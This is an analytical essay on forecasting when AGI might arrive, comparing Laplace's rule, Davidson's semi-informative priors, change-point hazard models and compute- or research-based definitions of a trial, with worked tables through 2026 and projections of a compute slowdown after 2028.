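A new regime can change a forecast in two ways. It can restart the count of failures, so that earlier ones no longer count as evidence against AGI, and it can raise the rate that the forecaster expected before seeing any failures. The repaired Laplace rule makes both changes at once without making the second explicit, while Davidson's formula handles them separately.

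With yearly trials and one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(N + n), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures that count. Only the sum N + n matters, so, as Davidson points out, someone who started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures is in the same position as someone who started at 1/20 and has seen none.

Starting the count in 2012 instead of 1956 removes 56 failures from this sum. For Laplace's rule, where N is 2, the sum falls from 73 to 17 and the yearly chance more than quadruples. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the sum falls from 371 to 315, so the yearly chance rises only slightly. Replacing 1/300 with 1/50 lowers the sum by another 250, to 65. The next table shows the effect of each change separately, again as of the end of 2026.

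| First-trial probability | Start of the clock | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2039 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1956 | 1/371 | 3% | 17% |
| 1/300 | 2012 | 1/315 | 4% | 19% |
| 1/50 | 1956 | 1/121 | 10% | 38% |
| 1/50 | 2012 | 1/65 | 17% | 54% |

A forecaster who starts from Davidson's preferred 1/300 and only discards the years before 2012 therefore has no reason to expect AGI much sooner. The forecast changes substantially only if the forecaster also says that AGI was several times more likely per year after 2012 than anyone should have thought in 1956. Discarding the earlier years matters more when the rate is high, because 56 years of failure are then more surprising. At 1/50, it raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 from 10% to 17%.

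The higher rate needs a separate argument, for example one about the growth of research or compute. Davidson thought that a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be hard to justify for yearly trials, so the last row is at the edge of what he considered defensible, although he was considering the whole field and not an era that began after fifty years of research. The absence of AGI since 2012 is only weak evidence against starting at 1/50, because a forecaster who did so in 2012 should have given a 77% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026.

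Hindsight is a bigger worry, and here it raises the number instead of lowering it. Anyone who chooses 1/50 today already knows how much AI improved after 2012. If that knowledge is the real reason for the higher number, the forecaster should not raise the forecast again for the same progress.

### How much the old rate says about the new one

At the opposite extreme from unrelated rates, the forecaster knows exactly how much the rate jumped but not what it was before the jump. This is the Matthews and Farewell model with ρ fixed.

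Suppose the rate rose sixfold in 2012, and the prior on the original rate has a mean of 1/300. Each year before 2012 had a sixth of the cumulative hazard of a later year, so a year without AGI in that period counts as a sixth of a failure, and the 56 years under the old rate count as 9.3 years under the new one. The new rate has a prior mean of 1/50. Updating on the years before 2012 lowers the mean to 1/59, and updating on the fifteen years since lowers it to 1/74. The chance of AGI is then 15% by the end of 2039 and 50% by the end of 2100. When the two rates were treated as unrelated, a prior mean of 1/50 gave 17% and 54%.

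Keeping the old failures therefore makes little difference here, provided that the jump was sixfold. With no jump, the same prior gives 3% by the end of 2039. The size of the jump deserves more debate than whether the years before 2012 should count.

Davidson used the same kind of weighting for the very early start-times. The unadjusted calculation assumes that an ancient year was as likely to produce AGI as a modern one, which is why the probabilities in the 5000 BC row are so small. Davidson instead weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, so that an average year since 1956 counted as one trial. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.22% to about 3%. In effect, the hazard has fixed ratios between periods and one unknown overall level.

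Most forecasters would want something between these extremes, because the old failures are informative only if the same obstacles remain. If early researchers failed because their computers were too slow, their record is weak evidence about researchers with fast ones. It might be strong evidence if they failed because nobody understood how to make a machine learn from a few examples.

Statisticians have several ways to partly link neighbouring intervals. *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models* (2024) describes a prior for each interval that centres on the value in the previous one. Hardcastle and colleagues discuss random-walk priors, in which the logarithm of the hazard takes a random step up or down at each change-point. Their own model adds a drift, so that experts can specify where they expect the hazard to go in the long run. It also includes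 a prior on the step sizes, which pulls the whole curve towards a constant rate.

A random step raises the expected hazard even when a rise and a fall by the same factor are equally likely. If the rate is equally likely to have tripled or fallen to a third, the average is 1.67 times the old rate. A forecaster who models a change in 2012 this way, with no idea whether it helped, therefore raises the expected hazard by two-thirds.

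In a study with many patients, the data can outweigh a poor choice of link, but AGI forecasts have too little data for that. A sceptic with a strong prior for a constant rate and an enthusiast who expects a large jump will both find the absence of AGI in 2026 unsurprising, so it will not settle their disagreement.

### When the date of the jump is uncertain

Hardcastle and colleagues warn that when the change-points are fixed in advance, the hazard is sensitive to the choice, especially beyond the end of the data. Their model treats the dates as unknown. It draws the number of change-points in the observed period from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur at a steady average rate, and places them uniformly at random over that period. *Kairosis* (2024), a method for combining forecasts, models only the latest change-point, because forecasts made before it may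 be out of date. Its prior assumes that each interval between forecasts has the same chance p of containing a change, so the chance that the latest change came k intervals ago is p(1 − p)ᵏ.

The same prior would suit the start date of a regime. If each year has a 5% chance of beginning a new regime in AI research, there is a 54% chance that the latest one began within the past fifteen years and a 3% chance that none has begun in 71 years. The 5% would be a guess, but picking 2012 as the start date is a more confident guess.

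A smaller example shows how the averaging works. Give equal weight to four hypotheses: the rate never jumped, or it jumped in 2000, in 2012 or in 2020. Under all four, the original rate has a prior mean of 1/300. After a jump, the new rate has an unrelated prior with a mean of 1/50. For each hypothesis, multiply the chance of no AGI before the jump by the chance of none since. For the 2012 jump this is

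300/356 × 50/65 = 65%

Then shift the weights in proportion to these chances.

| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 | Weight at the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 25% | 81% | 29% | 3% |
| Jump in 2000 | 25% | 57% | 21% | 14% |
| Jump in 2012 | 25% | 65% | 24% | 17% |
| Jump in 2020 | 25% | 72% | 26% | 19% |

The combined chance of AGI is 13% by the end of 2039 and 42% by the end of 2100. Seventy-one years without AGI have barely changed the weights, so they are weak evidence about whether or when a jump occurred. *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models* treats fairly flat final weights over change-points as a sign that the data provide little information. Even if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2039, the weight on "no jump" would rise only to 33%.

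The forecaster has to keep updating these weights when looking ahead, even though the updates are small. Davidson shows why with an imaginary button. There is a 50% chance that the button works, in which case each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and a 50% chance that it never makes a sound. Someone who doesn't update after silent presses will put the chance of a sound at 25% on every press, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But the true chance can't exceed 50%, the chance that the button works at all. In the same way, a forecaster who kept the four weights fixed would overstate the chance that AGI arrives within any long period.

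A late start-time also makes a hypothesis harder to discredit. Davidson initially gave equal weight to the central yearly model and to a model in which the number of AI researchers grows quickly. With a start-time of 1956, the failures up to 2020 reduced the second model's weight from 50% to 38%. With a start-time of 2000, its weight fell only to 48%, because fewer failures counted against it. A forecaster who compares regimes should therefore state what each hypothesis implies for the years before its jump, as the table does by multiplying both periods.

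Uncertainty about the date also partly answers the objection that a real hazard would rise smoothly rather than jump. Davidson suggests that people who think AGI was impossible in the first ten years of research could start the clock in 1966, but concedes that the real chance would have risen slowly and smoothly rather than jumping from zero that year. Being unsure of the date makes a forecaster's curve smoother. If the jump could have come in any year between 1990 and 2020, the predictive hazard can climb gradually over those decades, even though each possible history contains a sudden step.

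Some people are more unsure whether the current regime can produce AGI at all than when the jump will happen. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* thinks that either ordinary progress in deep learning is enough, which makes AGI most likely within about two decades, or a major scientific breakthrough is still missing and could come at any time. In a piecewise model, the hazard has already jumped in the first case and stays low until some future change-point in the second.

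### Jumps that have not happened yet

None of the calculations so far allows for that second possibility, because they let the rate change in the past and then hold it fixed until 2100. Medical statisticians have argued over the same shortcut. Hardcastle and colleagues describe an approach that uses the rate in the last observed interval for the entire future, and report that it proved controversial, partly because it can't include prior knowledge about long-term risk. *Extrapolation of Relative Treatment Effects using Change-point Survival Models* responds to a related criticism, that only the final interval informs the forecast. Earlier intervals inform it too if the model links the intervals, as it does when two treatments' hazards converge over time. But linking past intervals does not by itself let the rate change in the future.

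A few published models come close to including future jumps. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), transformative AI requires several technical breakthroughs of differing difficulty. Each year, households in that economic model learn only that transformative AI has not arrived. The paper mentions a possible extension in which households can count the breakthroughs, which would make their hazard jump whenever one occurred. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI progress as a self-accelerating process, also as an illustration, not a forecast. In that model, the timing is tightly predictable if progress consists of many small ideas and widely spread if it consists of a few large ones.

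*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a constant hazard of 2% a year for the world leaving its current "epistemic regime", after which historical trends would no longer apply. Answers to related questions in a forecasting tournament on existential risk implied a much lower figure, between 0.05% and 0.7% a year. The 2% figure also draws on estimates of a much earlier change.

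That event is broader than a jump in the hazard of AGI, but the numbers can illustrate one. Suppose the hazard of AGI is 0.5% a year at the end of 2026, and each year there is some chance of a breakthrough that permanently raises the hazard to 5%.

| Yearly rate of breakthroughs | Chance of AGI by the end of 2039 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 31% |
| 0.2% | 7% | 38% |
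| 2% | 12% | 74% |

With a 2% chance of a breakthrough each year, the predictive hazard rises from 0.5% at the end of 2026 to 1.3% at the end of 2039 and 2.3% at the end of 2100, if AGI has not arrived by then. Under Laplace's rule and Davidson's, the hazard could only fall. Allowing for future jumps doubles the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 and lowers the chance of no AGI by the end of 2100 from 69% to 26%.

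## Should the hazard follow the calendar, or research and compute?

The usual explanation for a jump in the hazard of AGI is the effort that people put into AI research, which has grown unevenly. The compute in the largest training run (the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system) has grown fivefold in some years and much less in others. If more compute means more chances to build AGI, the hazard per year should be higher when compute is growing faster.

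To make this precise, let x be the base-10 logarithm of the compute in the largest training run so far, so that x rises by one whenever the largest run becomes ten times larger. Let g(x) be the chance of AGI per unit of x, given that it did not arrive with less compute. In a short time Δt, x rises by (dx/dt)Δt, and the chance of AGI in that time is g(x) multiplied by this rise. Dividing by Δt gives the hazard per year:

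h(t) = g(x) × dx/dt

Suppose g is 0.02 for every tenfold increase in compute. If the largest run doubles every year, x rises by 0.30 a year and the hazard is 0.6% a year. If the run starts growing fivefold every year, x rises by 0.70 a year and the hazard rises to 1.4% a year. The yearly hazard has more than doubled, even though a tenfold increase in compute is no more likely to produce AGI than before.

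This also determines how much the early failures should count, which is a matter of judgement in the piecewise model. A year without AGI counts in proportion to how much x rose during it. The cumulative hazard is g added up over x, so the chance of AGI by the time compute reaches a given level doesn't depend on how long compute takes to get there, and faster growth only brings the date forward.

Davidson used a crude version of this idea to give the years before 1956 less weight than modern ones. Weighting by world population, for example, assumes that twice as many people make twice as much technological progress. The extra failures before 1956 most affect a forecast that starts from Laplace's 1/2, lowering it for 2036 from 20% to between 5% and 7%, depending on whether the weights come from population, economic growth or technological progress.

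### Trials measured in research

For the period since 1956, Davidson tried two definitions of a trial that follow the inputs to AI research directly. One is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years that people have spent on AI. It comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Past progress makes research more productive if φ is positive, and makes ideas harder to find if φ is negative. Davidson takes φ to be below 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology kept improving at a roughly constant percentage rate. Solving the equation shows that A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years, at least when R is large. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by about 1/(1−φ)%.

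Davidson also has to assume that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which the equation doesn't imply. This assumption reflects uncertainty about whether AGI needs ten times more progress or ten thousand times more.

If the number of researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, every year eventually contains the same number of trials, and counting researcher-years gives the same forecast as counting calendar years. The forecast depends on whether AI research grows faster than a typical field. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, a year contains about 4.2 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year becomes about 1/1,270 per trial.

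For AI itself, Davidson used growth of 11% a year, based on the number of published papers. That is 10.5 trials a year, or about 670 failures from 1956 to 2020 and 168 more trials by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is

168/(1,270 + 670 + 168) = 8%

compared with 4% for calendar years. The result depends on both growth rates. If AI research grew by only 3% a year, the chance would be 3.2%, and at 21% it would be 11%. If a typical field grew by 8.6% a year instead of 4.3%, the central 8% would become 5.1%.

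AI research has probably grown faster than 11% a year since then. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), cites an estimate that the yearly number of machine-learning papers has doubled about every two years. If the number of researchers had grown that fast since 2020, total researcher-years would have roughly tripled by the end of 2026, giving about 115 trials in six years, compared with 63 in Davidson's central case. However, papers are a poor measure of research effort, especially if AI makes them easier to write.

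### Trials measured in compute

Davidson's other definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run to date. Davidson thought the total compute used in AI research would be a better measure, but it is harder to estimate and forecast. The count starts with $1 of compute in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of about 10¹¹, and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on training GPT-3. The lower price and higher spending together make about 4,090 trials.

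Davidson derived the first-trial probability by comparing the effects of compute and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gives a first-trial probability of around 1/6,350.

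The number of trials still to come depended on spending. Davidson assumed that compute would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest run would then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The lower figure implies about 770 more trials after 2020, and a chance of AGI of

770/(6,350 + 4,090 + 770) = 7%

Davidson also tried to estimate the first-trial probability from biology, again assuming that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The "lifetime anchor" gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ operations, roughly what a brain performs in its first 30 years. The "evolutionary anchor" gives it a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. It also rules out AGI below 10²¹ operations, the amount a brain performs in two weeks.

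| Chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020 | Largest run costs $100 million | Largest run costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform model | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

(The log-uniform model treats each tenfold increase between the two-week and evolutionary figures as equally likely to be the one that produces AGI.)

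The evolutionary anchor gives higher chances than the lifetime anchor, even though it implies that AGI needs vastly more compute, because its start-time is later. Under the lifetime anchor, AGI had about even odds of arriving by 2020, so its absence counts heavily against a high rate. Its absence counts less under the evolutionary anchor, where the count began only at 10²¹ operations and GPT-3 used just 300 times that many.

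Davidson didn't literally believe any of these biological hypotheses. They are mainly useful as a check, and their results are within a factor of about two of those from the comparison with research, which is itself speculative. Averaging everything gives 15% by 2036, nearly four times the figure for calendar years. With a high first-trial probability and a start-time of 2000, the chance is 12% for calendar years, 25% for researcher-years and 28% for compute.

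Davidson gave the three definitions equal or nearly equal weight. The compute version uses more information about AI research but is more speculative. Someone who chose 1/300 a year because they expected AI research to grow unusually fast would count that growth twice if they then raised the forecast because of it.

### What happened to the largest run after 2020

The $100 million case has already failed as a forecast of compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about fifty million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. An earlier Epoch AI summary listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The next table converts these figures into Davidson's trials.

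| Largest run | Operations | Trials since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 750 |
| Davidson's $100 million case for 2036 | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 770 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9 × 10²⁶ | 800 |
| Davidson's $100 billion case for 2036 | 6.5 × 10²⁹ | 1,470 |

Six years therefore used all the trials that the lower case allowed for sixteen years, and more than half of those that the higher case allowed. Taken literally, the lower case now gives no chance of AGI before 2036, because no trials are left. These counts are fairly robust to errors in the estimates. If GPT-6 Astra had used half as much compute, Grok 4 would be the largest run and the total would fall by only about 50, to 750.

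Compute has not yet become a hundred times cheaper, so companies got there early by spending more. By July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 (Poleg, *The price of the frontier*). A run of GPT-6 Astra's size may have cost more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a chip completes in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. Under its assumptions, 9 × 10²⁶ operations would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion, but those assumptions are for an older generation of chips, so the real cost was probably lower.

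The 800 extra failures are only weak evidence that AGI is hard to build. In the version that compares compute with research, the chance of AGI during those trials was about 7%, and its absence lowers the estimated chance per trial from about 1/10,440 to 1/11,240. Even the lifetime anchor is not ruled out. GPT-6 Astra used almost a thousand times more compute than the anchor's central guess, but under that anchor there was about a 46% chance that AGI would need even more compute than that.

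A bigger problem is that the largest run no longer looks like a good measure of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced frontier AI capabilities (机器之心, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most", and discusses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them. Even that is less than Grok 4 used. Under Davidson's definition, none of these models would count as a trial, because somebody had already trained a larger one.

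OpenAI's results suggest the same thing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed set of text from the company's own codebase after the first stage of training. The error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Yet GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier, so the size of the largest run can't explain the acceleration.

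Total compute, Davidson's preferred measure, has probably grown faster. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Much of this compute goes to serving customers, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, and between 12% and 23% at two Chinese companies. A low share wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, because multiplying compute by a fixed number doesn't change how fast its logarithm grows. But nobody has published enough data to show whether the share has stayed constant.

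### Why the hazard might fall after 2030

If growth in compute can raise the hazard, slower growth should lower it. Growth at the recent pace can't last long. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After ten more years at that rate, the largest training run would use about ten million times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's.

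80,000 Hours argues that money might not be the main limit on compute growth. Making training runs another hundred times larger after 2028 would require trillions of dollars, but AI companies might be able to afford it if their revenue keeps tripling every year. Chip supply is harder to expand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures all the leading AI chips, already uses around half of its most advanced capacity for them. AI companies have taken capacity from mobile phones, but after one more doubling they would have to wait for TSMC to build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML.

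80,000 Hours suggests that from 2029, ASML might be able to support only 20% more chip production a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with roughly 200% now. Electricity is another constraint. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold increase would raise that to 40%.

The supply of researchers is limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and the field can't repeat that growth many times before it runs out of talented people. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing quickly until the end of the decade and more slowly in the early 2030s. If the growth of both compute and the workforce slowed dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. 80,000 Hours concludes that if AI that can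 contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, its yearly chance of arriving will fall substantially.

In the formula, moving from fivefold growth to 50% growth a year cuts dx/dt from 0.70 to 0.18 a year, so the hazard falls by three-quarters even if g stays the same. Starting from threefold growth, it falls by nearly two-thirds. Davidson already included a similar slowdown in the forecasts for 2100, assuming that growth in the number of AI researchers would drop from 11% to 4% a year in 2036 and that spending on the largest run would stop rising at $1 billion.

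Davidson's compute version can be updated with these growth rates, again using the comparison with research. Suppose the largest run grows between threefold and fivefold a year until the end of 2030, and by 50% a year after that. This gives about 690 to 890 more trials by the end of 2036, and a 6% or 7% chance of AGI by then. Most of that chance falls before 2031. The percentages are low because the first-trial probability is low, but someone who thinks AGI is ten times more likely per trial should still expect the yearly hazard to fall when growth slows.

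### When growth will slow

Some measures already show slower growth. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity must eventually slow to match.

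Training compute has also grown because companies let runs last longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to this, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, planned for January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, less than twice the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Physical capacity leaves room for much larger runs than that. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) projected that one Microsoft site would be able to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. If a company used the whole site for a single three-month run, it could train a model with around fifteen times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Leading AI developers can also take a larger share of the world's compute, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced were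 together probably using less than half of it at the end of 2025.

80,000 Hours expects rapid growth until at least 2028, then a gradual slowdown. It reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also projects a gradual slowdown, and that a simple Epoch AI model based on construction delays gives a broadly similar result. So the best current guess is that the hazard declines over several years from about 2028 rather than dropping suddenly in 2030.

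### What could keep the hazard high

Several replies to this argument accept that compute will grow more slowly but deny that the hazard must fall by as much. The most obvious is that companies facing trillions of dollars in lost revenue would find ways around the shortages. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years and could invest far more. But chip factories take time to build, so this is a better reason to think growth might recover in the 2030s than to think it would never slow.

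Another reply is that better algorithms can replace compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, and the small training runs behind some of the 2026 Claude models are consistent with this. If algorithms kept improving at this rate, a slowdown in compute growth would matter much less. But researchers test new algorithms with experiments that need compute, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so algorithmic progress would probably slow too, though perhaps later and by less.

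Falling prices could bring AGI without anyone training a larger model, because Davidson's AGI has to cost no more than a human, and a system could be capable enough but still too expensive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. But Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand appears to be growing faster than supply. That could keep prices up or leave less compute for research. Better algorithms are one cause of falling prices, so a forecaster shouldn't count the two as fully separate reasons to expect AGI sooner.

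AI might take over AI research, and this reply could change the forecast more than any other. The research workforce would then grow with the supply of compute, not with the number of talented people. If total research effort tripled every year, there would be 110 researcher-year trials a year, compared with 10.5 in Davidson's central case. That probably overstates the effect, since millions of AI researchers would still share limited compute for their experiments. But even a fraction of the effect would outweigh the slowdown, so the hazard around 2030 would rise instead of falling.

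80,000 Hours treats this as a race between AI-led research and the shortages. A forecaster who doesn't know which will win should average over both outcomes and keep updating. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, for example, it becomes more likely that AI-led research didn't work well enough. The predictive hazard should then fall for that reason as well as because compute is growing more slowly.

Growth could also slow sooner because companies choose to slow it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training, and that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal for companies to agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they can monitor them well enough.

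The effect of a pause on the hazard depends on what counts as a trial. A year's pause doesn't change the hazard if trials are calendar years, but if they are increases in the largest training run, the hazard is zero until someone trains a larger model. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, their first run afterward could be much larger than the last one before it, so many of the delayed trials would happen at once.

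## Can any data show that the hazard has jumped?

Faster growth in research and compute is a reason to expect a higher hazard of AGI, but it doesn't measure that hazard. The only direct evidence is that AGI has not arrived, and this can never favour a hazard that jumped upward over an otherwise identical one that didn't.

The probability of no AGI so far is exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. A higher hazard at any past date increases H, which makes the absence of AGI less probable. In the earlier example, the hazard is 0.1% a year from 1956 to 2011 and 5% a year since, which gives a 45% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026. If the hazard had stayed at 0.1%, the chance would have been 93%, so AGI's absence favours the flat path by about two to one.

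The path with the jump makes the absence of transformative AI so far about 16 times more likely than a constant 5% annual hazard since 1956 does. That advantage comes only from its low hazard before 2012, so it is not evidence that the hazard has been 5% since then.

A constant hazard of about 1.1% a year since 1956 adds up to the same H as the path with the jump, so both give a 45% chance of no AGI so far. No analysis of the record could tell them apart, yet the path with the jump implies a 48% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, while the constant hazard implies 14%.

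### What the absence of AGI rules out

The absence of events so far is at least evidence against very high rates. A common convention is to reject any rate that would have given less than a 5% chance of seeing no events. For a constant rate λ over T years, that chance is exp(−λT), which falls below 0.05 when λ is above about 3.0/T.

| Period without AGI | Years | 95% upper limit on the yearly rate |
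|---|---|---|
| 1956–2011 | 56 | 0.054 |
| 2012–2026 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 1956–2026, if the rate never changed | 71 | 0.042 |

The limit for the deep-learning era is nearly four times the limit for the years before it, but only because the era is shorter. A new regime always starts out almost unconstrained. At the end of 2012 the limit for the new regime was 3.0 a year, and it will not fall to 0.05 until the end of 2071. (A 95% limit doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being lower. That would depend on the prior.)

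The limits also don't show whether the rate changed. They are consistent with a rate of 0.01 before 2012 and 0.10 afterwards, a constant rate of 0.01, or a fall from 0.01 to zero. A standard statistical test would compare the best-fitting models with and without a jump. With no arrivals, both have a rate of zero and fit the record perfectly, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

A forecaster with priors over the rates can still compare models, though the result is usually undramatic. Suppose that at the start of 2012 someone gives equal weight to two of them. In one, deep learning has just begun a new regime with a first-trial probability of 1/50. In the other nothing has changed, and the forecast still rests on a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the 56 failures since 1956. With one virtual success, the chances of no AGI over the next fifteen years are:

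- with a jump, 50/(50 + 15) = 77%
- without a jump, 356/(356 + 15) = 96%

By the end of 2026, fifteen years without AGI should have lowered the weight on the jump only slightly, from 50% to 0.77/(0.77 + 0.96), or 44%. Whatever the initial weight, this evidence multiplies the odds of a jump by 0.80, so 20% would fall to 17% and 80% would fall to 76%.

More years without AGI would lower the weight on the jump only slowly. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, the weight falls to 41%, and by the end of 2100 to 31%. It never falls below 12%, however long AGI takes, because both models allow for the possibility that AGI is far harder than expected, and over very long periods their survival probabilities shrink in proportion to each other.

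A bolder claim would be easier to test. If the first model had fixed the rate at 0.20 a year, with no uncertainty, its weight would have dropped from 50% to 5% by now. The model with the cautious jump has kept more of its weight because it never made AGI likely within fifteen years.

AGI's arrival would be more informative, but it would still be only one data point. If AGI came in 2030, the weight on the 1/50 model would rise from its original 50% to 81%, because an arrival in that year was about four times as likely under that model as under the alternative.

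### The weights on Davidson's rival rules

Davidson compared rules in this way for the forecasts made at the end of 2020.

The next table shows how 64 years of failure change the initial weights in the central case. It uses the first-trial probabilities from the previous section, including 1/6,350 for both versions of the compute rule.

| Rule | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Updated weight |
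|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years from 1956 | 30% | 82% | 32% |
| Researcher-years from 1956 | 30% | 65% | 25% |
| Compute, counted from 1956 | 15% | 61% | 12% |
| Compute, counted from 10²¹ operations | 15% | 92% | 18% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% |

The two compute rules give each 1% increase in compute the same initial chance of success. They began with equal weights, but the rule with the late start now has 1.5 times the weight of the other, because only about 570 failures count against it, compared with 4,090 for the rule that starts in 1956. This gain is justified only if AGI was out of reach before the later start-time.

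All of these changes are small compared with the disagreement over the initial weights, which Davidson set by intuition. The calendar-year rule starts with a weight of 50% in the low case and 10% in the high case. In the central case, its weight changed by two percentage points after 64 years of failure.

### Choosing the date with hindsight

If the record can't show whether the hazard jumped, it can't show when either, and a sceptic can object that forecasters pick the date to get the answer they want. Even after AGI arrives, a jump can be made to fit that one event as closely as anyone likes. Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030. The best-fitting constant rate since 1956 is then one arrival in 75 years. A model with no hazard before 2012 and one arrival in 19 years afterwards makes the observed date four times as probable. Moving the jump to the start of 2030 and refitting the rate makes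 the date 75 times as probable as under the constant rate, and moving it to the day before the arrival makes it more than 27,000 times as probable.

Since AGI hasn't arrived, nobody can yet choose the date of a jump in the hazard to fit when it arrived. Hindsight can still affect the choice, because people know how AI has developed so far. The year 2012 looks like a turning point because deep learning went on to do so well, while earlier waves of excitement now look like false starts. Someone in the early 1980s could also have seen a turning point in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists.

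One way to check for this is to apply the rule behind the choice to the whole of history. Suppose a forecaster had decided in 1956 that every wave of excitement begins a new regime with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and an unrelated rate. With waves starting in 1956, 1982 and 2012, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 would be

50/76 × 50/80 × 50/65 = 32%

A model that keeps the hazard at 1/300 until 2012 and treats only the last wave as special gives 65%. The general rule does half as well because it also treats the two earlier waves as special, and they came to nothing. A forecaster who counts only the latest wave should have a reason beyond the fact that it hasn't ended yet, and compute is a plausible one.

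The best defence against picking the date in hindsight is to name the trigger before it happens. 80,000 Hours did this when it tied a future fall in the hazard to slower growth in compute and in the research workforce, which anyone can check without knowing when AGI will come. Davidson's start-time of 2000 is a partial example. Davidson chose it two decades later, but based it on the price of computing power comparable to the brain's, and nothing AI achieved in 2000 would have suggested that date. Still, naming a trigger in advance only helps justify the date of the jump. Someone who correctly predicts that compute will grow faster has not shown that the hazard rises with it, or by how much.

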